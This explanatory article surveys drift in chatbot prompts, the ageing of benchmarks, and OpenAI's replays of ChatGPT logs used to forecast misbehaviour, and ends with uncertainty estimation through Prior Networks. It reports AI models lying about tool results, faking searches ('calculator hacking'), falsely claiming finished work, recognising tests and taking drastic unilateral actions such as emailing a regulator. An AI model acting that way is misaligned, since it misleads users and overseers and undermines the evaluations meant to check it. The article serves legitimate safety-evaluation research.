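People keep finding new uses for a chatbot, but most settle on a way of addressing it within three to five conversations. By the 20th conversation, an average user has made about 14 kinds of request in only three or four kinds of wording. The differences between users' wording stayed about as large as they were at the start. Words from a user's first five conversations were 6 to 49 times as common in that user's later prompts as in those of people who hadn't started with them. Some of this is personality, because polite people are polite throughout, but an effect remained after the researchers allowed for each user's general tendencies.

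A new model can change these habits. Zhu and colleagues studied 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The wording of their first prompts to GPT-4 differed from that of their last prompts to GPT-3.5 by about as much as a new user's early prompts differ from one another. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* describes a related effect, in which visitors to its site ask a new model the same well-known trick questions, so the mix of prompts shifts for a while after a release.

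User prompts seem to change over time more because new users arrive than because existing users change their habits. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Over six months, simple fact lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of all tasks on the service, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. On measures such as message complexity, the user population as a whole changed about three times as much as the average individual user. People who joined later used the chatbot differently than earlier users did, starting on their first day.

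If WildChat's population changed in the same way, later months contain more late adopters, so the month pairs and the user-group pairs in LENS partly measure the same thing. A test set made from a service's logs may then remain useful for the people who wrote the prompts after it stops representing the service as a whole. WildChat is only a rough guide to how fast this happens elsewhere, since its users most resemble Copilot's most active users.

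### How a benchmark ages

LENS has no fixed benchmark, but a benchmark is also a sample from a particular period and population. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) directly measured how quickly such a sample loses its value. They calculated the accuracy of 19 open models on each year's items in 12 datasets of dated material, such as medical questions, patents, legal citations and software flaw reports. They then used each model's score on one year's items to predict its score on a later year's.

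The error grew with the age of the items at every lag from one to eight years. On LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled as the age of the test rose from one month to 12. Whether scores rose or fell on newer items depended on the task, so a buyer can't assume that an old score is too high. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did better on newer items in a set of questions about the news but worse on newer items in a test of predicting scientific citations.

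Most benchmarks combine questions from many years into one score, which makes the problem worse. For example, if a model scores 60%, 64%, 68% and 72% on four successive years of questions and will score 76% on the next, the pooled score of 66% underestimates the next year's result by ten points, while the latest year's score underestimates it by four. Across the real datasets, using only the latest year reduced the average error by about a third.

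Ageing does less damage to comparisons between models, because all the scores often move together. With monthly data, using only the latest month improved the predicted scores but did not help to pick the best model. With yearly data, methods that took dates into account roughly halved how often the chosen model was more than two percentage points worse than the best one. However, the datasets contain professional and scientific material, so they don't show how fast a set of chatbot prompts goes out of date. A company can check that by grading recent conversations from its own traffic, which may also reveal changes in how often its model misbehaves.

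Benchmarks also become outdated through concept shift, which happens when the correct answers to their questions change but the answer key isn't updated. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared five popular factual benchmarks with current information and found that a considerable portion of the answers were out of date.

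## OpenAI's forecasts from replayed user conversations

A company that runs a chatbot can use its logs to test how a new model handles its users' requests before releasing it. The company has the model write the next reply in each of many past conversations, then grades the replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method on four of OpenAI's GPT-5 models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often a new model would misbehave, for instance by lying about what a tool had returned, but not how many of its answers would be correct.

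### How a replay works

Deployment Simulation, as OpenAI calls the method, has five steps.

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model replies to that message.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
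4. For each kind on the list, a language model with fixed instructions labels the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the new model, the same grader labels its replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Let h be a conversation up to a user's message, and m(h) the probability that the new model misbehaves in its reply. If Q_old and Q_new are the query distributions before and after the release, then

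forecast = Σ Q_old(h) · m(h)

rate after release = Σ Q_new(h) · m(h)

The average over replayed conversations and the average in real use both measure one model's behaviour, like a benchmark score and the average for users. Unlike a reweighted benchmark, a replay doesn't require anyone to sort questions into kinds, because a random sample of the log already contains every kind in about the right proportion. The forecast will be accurate if users keep sending the same mix and the model behaves in the replay as it would in ChatGPT. A replay does differ from real use in one way, because the new model continues conversations whose earlier replies came from the old one. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

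OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It left out conversations from business accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex and users who had not agreed to the use of their data, as well as any conversation with an attached file. Its list covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine were mostly forms of deception or shirking.

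A low rate on this list doesn't imply accurate answers. The grader counts a "fabricated fact", for example, only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its written reasoning that it is false, so honest mistakes don't count. Forecasting accuracy in the same way would require knowing the right answer to each sampled message.

The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before they saw the outcomes. They registered a first set on March 6, 2026, made the simulation more realistic after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered new forecasts on April 20. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively.

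### Large changes and small ones

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with those from Challenging Prompts, a test of user conversations that made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI publishes with its releases. Among rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). These cases come from three releases and only from the nine kinds of harmful content that Challenging Prompts covers. A forum post with the same title as the paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, presents the 92% as a result for GPT-5.4, but only four of the 13 cases involve that model.

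The gap is partly due to the extremism category. The hard prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models, so they indicated no change at each release, which counted as wrong all three times. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. For the 14 changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, about as well as guessing would have done.

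Failure rates on hard prompts can still differ greatly from those in real use, because the prompts test only a few rare situations. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment in response to 21% of the hard prompts, but in only 0.06% of its replies to real users. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. The simulation had correctly predicted a decrease.

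The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

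OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. For a forecast of 10, an error of that size would mean a true rate of about 7 or 15. The forecast for lying about tools came within 5% of the new rate, even though the rate had tripled. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

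Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This sounds impressive, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always hundreds of times as common as others, so anyone who copied the previous model's rates would probably also get a high correlation. Williams and colleagues tested the forecasts against exactly that rule. They scored each forecast p against the observed rate r with the log loss

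−[r · ln p + (1 − r) · ln(1 − p)]

which is lowest when p equals r. The simulation had a lower loss than "no change" for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average loss was slightly higher. The simulation therefore did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2.

A few common misbehaviours dominate that average. Excluding fabricated facts would have made it favour the simulation, while excluding lying about tools would have made it favour "no change" much more strongly, so the average is weak evidence in either direction. Counting how often each forecast was closer is more informative. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues suggest that the simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most when the true change is small. The method is therefore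 useful mainly as a warning of large changes, but a developer can't know before a release which rates will change.

For 6 of 9 kinds of harmful content, the simulation also predicted GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than estimates based on the hard prompts did. It had been more accurate for 8 of 9 before the researchers corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates. The difference in average loss was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers don't treat the result as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

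The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found afterwards that an audit of the simulated replies would have revealed it before release. But calculator hacking was common, which made it easy to find. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Changed queries or an unfaithful copy

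Two things can make a replay forecast wrong: users may send different queries after the release, or the replay may not reproduce the conditions in which the model normally works. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that its own users had started. The forecast error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / actual = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / actual)

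All the rates are for GPT-5.4, and all except the actual rate come from replays. The first ratio reflects only the change in the conversations. The second reflects only the replay environment, because both of its rates use the same model and the same source of conversations.

Suppose GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 40 of every 100,000 real replies, but in 10 when it replays its own users' conversations and 20 when it replays conversations from GPT-5.2's users. The replay environment cuts the rate to a quarter, but using the older conversations doubles it, so the forecast of 20 is half the real rate. Because the two errors can partly cancel out, a forecast can be accurate even when both are large.

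The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst GPT-5.4 forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Changed queries can therefore account for a factor of at most about 2.5 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since fixed. This would plausibly affect calculator hacking, because a model can do it only with a browser tool.

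Changes in user queries had little effect here, partly because the queries had little time to change. The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from December 11 to January 31 and the GPT-5.4 outcomes from March 12 to 26, and both models ran in the same product. LENS also found that the age of WildChat prompts had only a small effect. A new tool or a new group of customers could change the mix of queries much more, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying their result to such cases. They also found that a misbehaviour's rate typically varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of that variation may come from updates to ChatGPT's hidden instructions, but it is still a reason to replay the most recent conversations available.

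#### Replaying work with tools

The environment is hardest to copy when the model is an agent, which carries out tasks by editing files and running programs. Researchers can't let an untested model act on live systems during a replay, and the files may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services.

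OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. GPT-5.4 was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no such help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A better judge might still spot differences.

OpenAI now replays user conversations before releasing models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that 0.056% of replies would break the company's harassment rules, but warned of "sometimes significant biases" in such figures. It also reported that, in replayed coding sessions, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, almost always at low severity. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reported that a later model had about half as many serious problems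 as its predecessor in a replay of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

### How easily a model can recognise a test

If a model can tell benchmark transcripts from real conversations, the two must differ in some visible way. Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in real use, in replays and in several tests. They then showed each one to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the transcript came from real use or an evaluation.

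| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
| SWE-Bench (fixing software bugs) | 100.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% |
| MonorepoBench (coding at OpenAI) | 99.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (internal questions) | 98.9% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.0% |

These percentages give a lower limit on the total variation distance between each test and real use, equal to the difference in how often transcripts from the two sources were labelled as tests. The limit is 0.989 − 0.054 = 0.935 for OpenAI-Proof QA, about 0.946 for SWE-Bench, and only 0.003 for replayed conversations. The true distance for replayed conversations could be much larger, because the detector may have missed differences that affect behaviour.

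A distance near 1 is expected because users rarely send benchmark questions word for word. The detection result shows that the difference is also obvious from a transcript's general form. The cues in the detector's written reasoning were mostly features such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the detector mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. GPT-5.2 could recognise the benchmark questions because they looked like exams, a familiar kind of text, so neither result implies that the questions were unfamiliar to it. Part of the difference comes from comparing coding tasks with chat, though the mathematics questions were just as easy to spot.

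Recognising a test matters more if the model then behaves differently. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that its alignment might be under test in 26.8% of the scheming tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It never did so on SWE-Bench or AIME, even though the detector labelled nearly all of those transcripts as tests. Identifying a test when asked is therefore different from thinking about it while working. The rate was lower in replays (0.007%) than in real conversations. A reply to the forum post suggests this is because tool errors, which can lead a model to reason that it may be in a test, are more common in real use.

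*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and tests another model in it over many turns. The researchers showed models one Petri transcript and one WildChat transcript and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the Petri transcript 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 chose it 1%. The researchers then had a copy of the tested model criticise each step of the scenario and suggest how to make it more like real use, which raised these rates to 26% and 6%.

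The more realistic scenarios also changed how the models behaved. Sonnet 4.6 scored worse for concerning behaviour because it complied with harmful requests hidden in routine work, though it had refused them when they were stated bluntly. GPT-5.5 scored better because the realistic scenarios no longer provoked drastic acts such as emailing a regulator, which had been its worst behaviour in the original tests. A comparison of two models on misbehaviour can therefore depend on how realistic the test is, just as a comparison of accuracy can depend on the mix of questions. The new scenarios strayed further from their intended subjects, especially for GPT-5.5, but it still improved in the scenarios that stayed on topic.

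### Replaying WildChat

Researchers without access to ChatGPT's private logs can replay public conversations from WildChat instead. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. The rates differed by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they replayed recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time.

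A factor of 2.44 is surprisingly good for conversations that were two to three years old and came from an unusual group of people. It suggests that how often a model misbehaves depends heavily on the model itself. For example, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the WildChat replay about as often as in real use, although WildChat's users had written to chatbots without a browser. Old queries can therefore reveal how a new model behaves even when they differ greatly from current traffic. For choosing between two models, though, 63.9% is not much better than chance.

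Another obstacle for external auditors is that companies don't usually publish their models' full reasoning. Without it, the average error for the misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll include six kinds in this group, among them calculator hacking and false claims to have finished the work, and report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the rest. This figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all misaligned behaviours, so a few extreme ratios probably inflate it. It is still plausible that WildChat is weaker here, because about 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

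#### Agreement with a synthetic audit

Sheahan and Carroll also compared companies by sending 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and having GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

The agreement between the WildChat and Petri results is surprising because Petri's scenarios are invented and target serious dangers, such as deception or resistance to oversight, while WildChat consists of ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is correct. WildChat may measure a broad safety trait that also determines how a model behaves when the stakes are high. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score largely reflects everyday failings,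 such as making things up or being too compliant, in which case the agreement would be little evidence about serious dangers.

The cautious explanation seems more likely, since developers have been improving many aspects of their models at once, and that alone will often make a newer model do better on both tests. The comparison also has weaknesses. An OpenAI model judged both OpenAI's models and its competitors', and repeating the test with another OpenAI model doesn't remove the possible bias. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. Still, models can easily tell Petri transcripts from WildChat ones, so the result shows that models can rank in nearly the same order on two very different sets of queries.

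### Benchmarks built from real requests

Replays are suited to measuring misbehaviour that a grader can recognise from the transcript. To measure how well a model does a task, researchers have instead turned real requests into benchmarks, usually by discarding or rewriting many of the requests.

An early example is *WildBench*, which Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built from WildChat. They removed very short and very long requests, as well as conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than five turns, and kept only one conversation per device. They also removed requests that three language models all rated as easy. The 1,024 remaining tasks have roughly the same mix of categories as WildChat but are much harder than what people usually send. Reweighting by category wouldn't correct this, because the easy requests are missing from every category. Among top models, WildBench scores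 correlated at up to 0.98 with Chatbot Arena ratings on hard prompts. This supports using WildBench to rank models, but doesn't show how well a model serves ordinary users.

#### Requests to an agent

Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealClawBench*, did something similar for OpenClaw, an agent that works with files and runs commands on a user's computer. They narrowed 76,155 sessions to 281 tasks, each with a reconstructed set of files and a program that checks the result. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 65.8% of the tasks.

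They also measured how much other benchmarks differ from real OpenClaw use. The table gives the total variation distance between each benchmark's mix of tasks and the mix in 11,638 later sessions, none of which contributed a task.

| Benchmark | Distance from later OpenClaw sessions |
|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 0.26 |
| WildClawBench | 0.43 |
| Claw-Eval | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench | 0.82 |
| WorkArena | 0.87 |
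| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.98 |
| WebArena | 1.00 |
| OSWorld | 1.00 |

The categories come from OpenClaw sessions, so a benchmark of tasks that OpenClaw's users never request gets a distance of 1, even if other people request them often. As Lv and colleagues point out, the distances measure how closely a benchmark matches one population. That population is also narrow, because all the sessions came from employees of one organisation.

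The mix of tasks affects how models compare here too. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 18 points on creating files but leads by 3 on fixing code, although a lead that small could be chance in a benchmark of this size. Lv and colleagues define a second score that weights each category by its share of real sessions, and the same correction would work for exam and practical questions.

Turning sessions into tasks also removed some of what makes real requests difficult. Lv and colleagues rewrote each message as a standalone instruction, filling in references to earlier conversation, and removed tasks that depend on taste. They replaced private services with stand-ins where they could and rejected the tasks where they couldn't. RealClawBench therefore can't measure how well a model handles requests that leave out information. Such omissions were a major cause of failure when the public used chatbots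 for medical advice.

#### Requests left as they were

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) work for K-Dense, a company that runs an agent for scientists. For *K-Bench*, they used the first messages of 178 user sessions word for word, with any attached files. They drew 200 sessions at random and dropped the 22 that didn't run to completion under all nine models, in some cases because a model refused. Since the requests have no answer key, three language models graded the work from 0 to 10, where 8 means a scientist would accept it with minor edits.

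Without an answer key, the result depends on the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 8.04, but it was also one of the three judges. The other two judges both ranked Claude Opus 5 first, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored it 1.8 points lower than they did. The judges agreed much more closely on the order of the other models. All nine models scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy.

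In K-Bench, 70% of requests came with files. The files lowered the weaker models' scores by 1.3 to 1.5 points and the strongest models' scores by almost nothing, so a benchmark with only typed questions would understate the differences between the models for these users. WildChat's users couldn't attach files, and OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations excluded every conversation that had an attachment.

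## Prior Networks and the separate measurement of unfamiliar inputs

Replaying past conversations shows how often a model misbehaves across many queries, but a developer may also want a warning when a single query is unlike anything in the model's training data. An ordinary network's answer probabilities don't provide a good warning. If the network assigns one third to each of three answers, the question may be evenly balanced, or the training data may have contained nothing like it. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) proposed a type of network that distinguishes these cases by separately measuring distributional uncertainty, which arises when an input differs from the training data.

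### Three sources of uncertainty in one formula

Let x be an input, y one of the possible answers and D the training data. Let θ stand for the network's parameters and μ for a list of probabilities, one for each answer. The probability of an answer is then

P(y | x, D) = ∬ P(y | μ) · p(μ | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dμ dθ

The factor P(y | μ) is the probability of the answer y under the list μ, and it represents data uncertainty. For a fair coin, μ is (½, ½), and knowing this exactly doesn't help predict the next toss.

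The term p(μ | x, θ) describes distributional uncertainty. For an input x, a network with parameters θ outputs a distribution over possible lists of probabilities μ, rather than a single list. This distribution should be narrow for inputs like those in the training data and wide for unfamiliar ones.

The last factor, p(θ | D), represents model uncertainty. It describes how plausible each parameter setting is given the training data, and it narrows as the data grow.

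The integral averages over all lists and all parameter settings, leaving one probability per answer. Finding the source of the uncertainty requires measuring the spread before averaging.

Earlier Bayesian methods lack the middle factor and treat unfamiliarity as part of model uncertainty. They typically compare several networks, called an ensemble, that all fit the training data, in the hope that their predictions will differ on an unfamiliar input. Malinin and Gales object that this is hard to ensure in a network with millions of parameters. *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a 2021 survey by Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, illustrates the problem with 50 networks trained to tell three species of iris apart by their petals. Given measurements far from those of any species, the networks still favoured the same two species. A single network of the kind Malinin and Gales proposed spread probability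 almost evenly.

The formula separates three kinds of uncertainty, but Malinin and Gales do not measure one of them, model uncertainty, in their experiments because they use a single trained network in place of p(θ | D).

### A distribution over probabilities

A Prior Network has to output a whole distribution over lists of probabilities. Malinin and Gales chose the Dirichlet distribution, whose density for K possible answers is

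Dir(μ | α) = Γ(α₀) / [Γ(α₁) · … · Γ(α_K)] · μ₁^(α₁ − 1) · … · μ_K^(α_K − 1)

The network outputs the positive numbers α₁ to α_K, and α₀ is their sum. The fraction containing the gamma function Γ only makes the total probability equal 1. The predicted probability of answer c is α_c/α₀, and a larger α₀ means a narrower spread around that prediction.

The α's can be read as counts. The distribution (1, 1, 1) treats every possible list of three probabilities as equally likely. Each time answer c is right, Bayes' rule adds one to α_c, so starting from there and seeing each answer 99 times gives (100, 100, 100). Both distributions predict one third for each answer, but each probability has a standard deviation of 24 percentage points under (1, 1, 1) and less than 3 under (100, 100, 100). The first distribution suits a question in a script absent from the network's training data, while the second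 suits a question about which of three lottery tickets will win, when the network has learned that the draw is fair.

Mutual information puts a number on the difference. It uses entropy, H(μ) = −Σ μ_c ln μ_c, which is 0 when one answer is certain and ln 3 ≈ 1.099 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when three answers are equally likely. The mutual information is

I = H(average of μ) − average of H(μ)

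Here H(average of μ) is the total uncertainty and the average of H(μ) is the expected data uncertainty. Their difference is the distributional uncertainty, which is zero if all plausible lists are the same.

In both examples the average list is one third for each answer, so the total uncertainty is ln 3. The data uncertainty requires the average of μ_c ln μ_c. Multiplying a Dirichlet density by μ_c gives α_c/α₀ times another Dirichlet density, in which α_c is larger by one. The average of ln μ_c under a Dirichlet is ψ(α_c) − ψ(α₀), where ψ is the digamma function. Therefore

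average of μ_c ln μ_c = (α_c/α₀) · [ψ(α_c + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

For whole numbers, ψ(m + 1) − ψ(n + 1) is the sum 1/(n + 1) + … + 1/m. If all three α's equal a, the data uncertainty is thus 1/(a + 1) + … + 1/(3a), which gives

for (1, 1, 1): I = ln 3 − (1/2 + 1/3) = 1.099 − 0.833 ≈ 0.27

for (100, 100, 100): I = ln 3 − (1/101 + … + 1/300) = 1.0986 − 1.0953 ≈ 0.003

The mutual information is about 80 times as high for the unfamiliar question as for the evenly balanced one, although the predicted probabilities are identical.

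### Teaching a network to recognise the unfamiliar

Ordinary training can't teach a network how large its α's should be. It rewards only the predicted probabilities α_c/α₀, which stay the same if all the α's double. Malinin and Gales therefore train on two sets of inputs and minimise

average over familiar inputs of KL(sharp target | Dir(α)) + average over unfamiliar inputs of KL(flat target | Dir(α))

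KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the network's Dirichlet. The flat target has every α equal to 1. The sharp target puts nearly all its weight on the correct answer, and the developer chooses its α₀. Malinin and Gales used 1,000 for handwritten digits and 100 for photographs. The resulting uncertainty can rank inputs from familiar to unfamiliar, but it is not a probability of error, because its scale depends on the developer's choice of α₀.

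Obtaining unfamiliar examples is the main practical difficulty, since nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the training data. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Malinin and Gales generated artificial images with a simple statistical model. For CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of object, they used CIFAR-100, which has photographs of other objects. They then tested the networks on further collections. The table shows AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image received a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, using the best score for each method. Guessing would give 50%. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by running one network many times with random parts switched off.

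| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | Monte Carlo dropout | Prior Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot (letters from many alphabets) | 98.8% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 90.8% | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (other objects) | 88.7% | 89.2% | 94.6% |

The improvement on CIFAR-10 is substantial and extends to images quite unlike those in CIFAR-100, but it did not extend to finding mistakes. For detecting wrong answers on CIFAR-10's own test images, the highest predicted probability gave an AUROC of 92.2% for the Prior Network and 92.4% for the ordinary network. A measure of the Dirichlet's spread did slightly worse, at 90.9%. On MNIST, the spread was clearly worse than the highest probability, at 92.9% compared with 99.0%.

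The results also depend on how spread is measured. Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to the MNIST images in both training and testing, which made many digits ambiguous. The AUROC of mutual information then fell from 99.5% to 22.3%, so by that measure the noisy digits usually looked less familiar than Omniglot's letters. Differential entropy, which measures the spread of the Dirichlet itself and is highest when the Dirichlet is flat, still scored 99.8%.

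The training objective probably explains the failure. If a blurred image could be a 3 or an 8, some training examples push the network towards a sharp Dirichlet at 3 and others towards one at 8. A single Dirichlet can cover both only if its α's are below 1, which puts most of the belief near the extremes. For three answers, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a mutual information of 0.84 nats, three times that of the flat distribution, but a far lower differential entropy. The clean result in the worked example therefore depends on the network giving something like (100, 100, 100) for a balanced question, which this training doesn't guarantee.

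### From pictures to sentences

A digit classifier chooses among ten labels, but a translation model with a vocabulary of 30,000 word fragments has more than 10^89 possible outputs of 20 fragments, so nobody can compute the entropy over all of them. Malinin and Gales later returned to ensembles in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) and estimated their disagreement from the few most probable translations. Ensemble disagreement combines model and distributional uncertainty, so this method gives up the three-way separation, but it needs no unfamiliar training examples.

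Ten networks were trained from different random starting points to translate English into German. The table shows how well the best measure of each type separated ordinary English news sentences from four kinds of unusual input.

| Unusual input | Total uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of spoken English | 74.1% | 75.0% |
| English with the words in random order | 84.5% | 96.9% |
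| French sentences | 27.1% | 80.7% |
| German sentences | 40.8% | 89.2% |

Total uncertainty was usually lower for French and German inputs than for English ones, because the networks tended to copy foreign words straight into the translation with high confidence. Disagreement was still high for both languages, which correctly marked the inputs as unfamiliar. But high disagreement was a less reliable sign of error, since copying a French sentence into a German translation is plainly wrong, while copying a German sentence is arguably right.

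Total uncertainty was better than measures of disagreement at finding bad translations of ordinary sentences. It scored 45.8%, while the best measure of disagreement scored 28.9%, on a scale where 100% means the measure ranks the translations perfectly by quality and 0% means it is useless. With a second set of networks, which translated into French, the scores were 39.0% and 32.4%.

#### Weather, Reddit and driving

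Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, found the same pattern in a dataset of real industrial tasks, one of which was to predict the type of rain or snow from weather measurements. An ensemble trained on data from tropical, dry and mild climates was right 68.2% of the time on new data from those climates and 46.7% of the time on data from snowy and polar ones. Disagreement among the ensemble's members distinguished the two groups of data with an AUROC of 83.7%, compared with 66.8% for total uncertainty, but total uncertainty was slightly better at identifying wrong predictions.

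Another task was translation from English into Russian. The training data were mostly news and parliamentary text, while the shifted test set was Reddit comments with slang, profanity and poor punctuation, much like many WildChat messages. The BLEU score against human translations fell from 30.1 on news to 21.5 on Reddit. Total uncertainty separated the two sources with an AUROC of 80.1%.

The driving task shows that uncertainty scores can also miss a harmful shift. When networks trained on data from Moscow predicted the paths of vehicles in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, the error of their best guess rose by about 30%. Their uncertainty scores distinguished the new cities from Moscow hardly better than chance, at 52%.

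Malinin and colleagues conclude that robustness and uncertainty should be judged together, because a model should have low uncertainty on shifted inputs it handles well. They replace the model's answers with correct ones, starting with the most uncertain, and measure how fast the remaining error falls. A model can score well by either making few errors or being uncertain about the ones it makes.

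### What pre-training changes

Malinin and Gales trained all their translation networks from scratch. Developers of modern language models instead train them first on a large amount of general text and then adapt them. *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) compared the two approaches on classification tasks in English, Danish and Finnish. The researchers fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early pre-trained model, and trained LSTMs, an older type of network, from scratch.

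To test the uncertainty scores, they checked whether words with higher uncertainty also had larger errors. Kendall's τ measures this agreement, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. The table shows the best τ for three of their models. The unfamiliar Danish texts were tweets, and the unfamiliar Finnish texts included hospital records, forum posts and poetry.

| Model | Danish, familiar | Danish, unfamiliar | Finnish, familiar | Finnish, unfamiliar |
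|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Single LSTM | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Ensemble of LSTMs | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Ulmer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned pre-trained models give better uncertainty estimates only on familiar data. The Danish results strongly support this, but that test has only 109 unfamiliar sentences. In Finnish, BERT's estimates also became less reliable on unfamiliar texts but remained better than those of the two LSTM models. A safer conclusion is that pre-training's advantage shrinks on unfamiliar data and may disappear.

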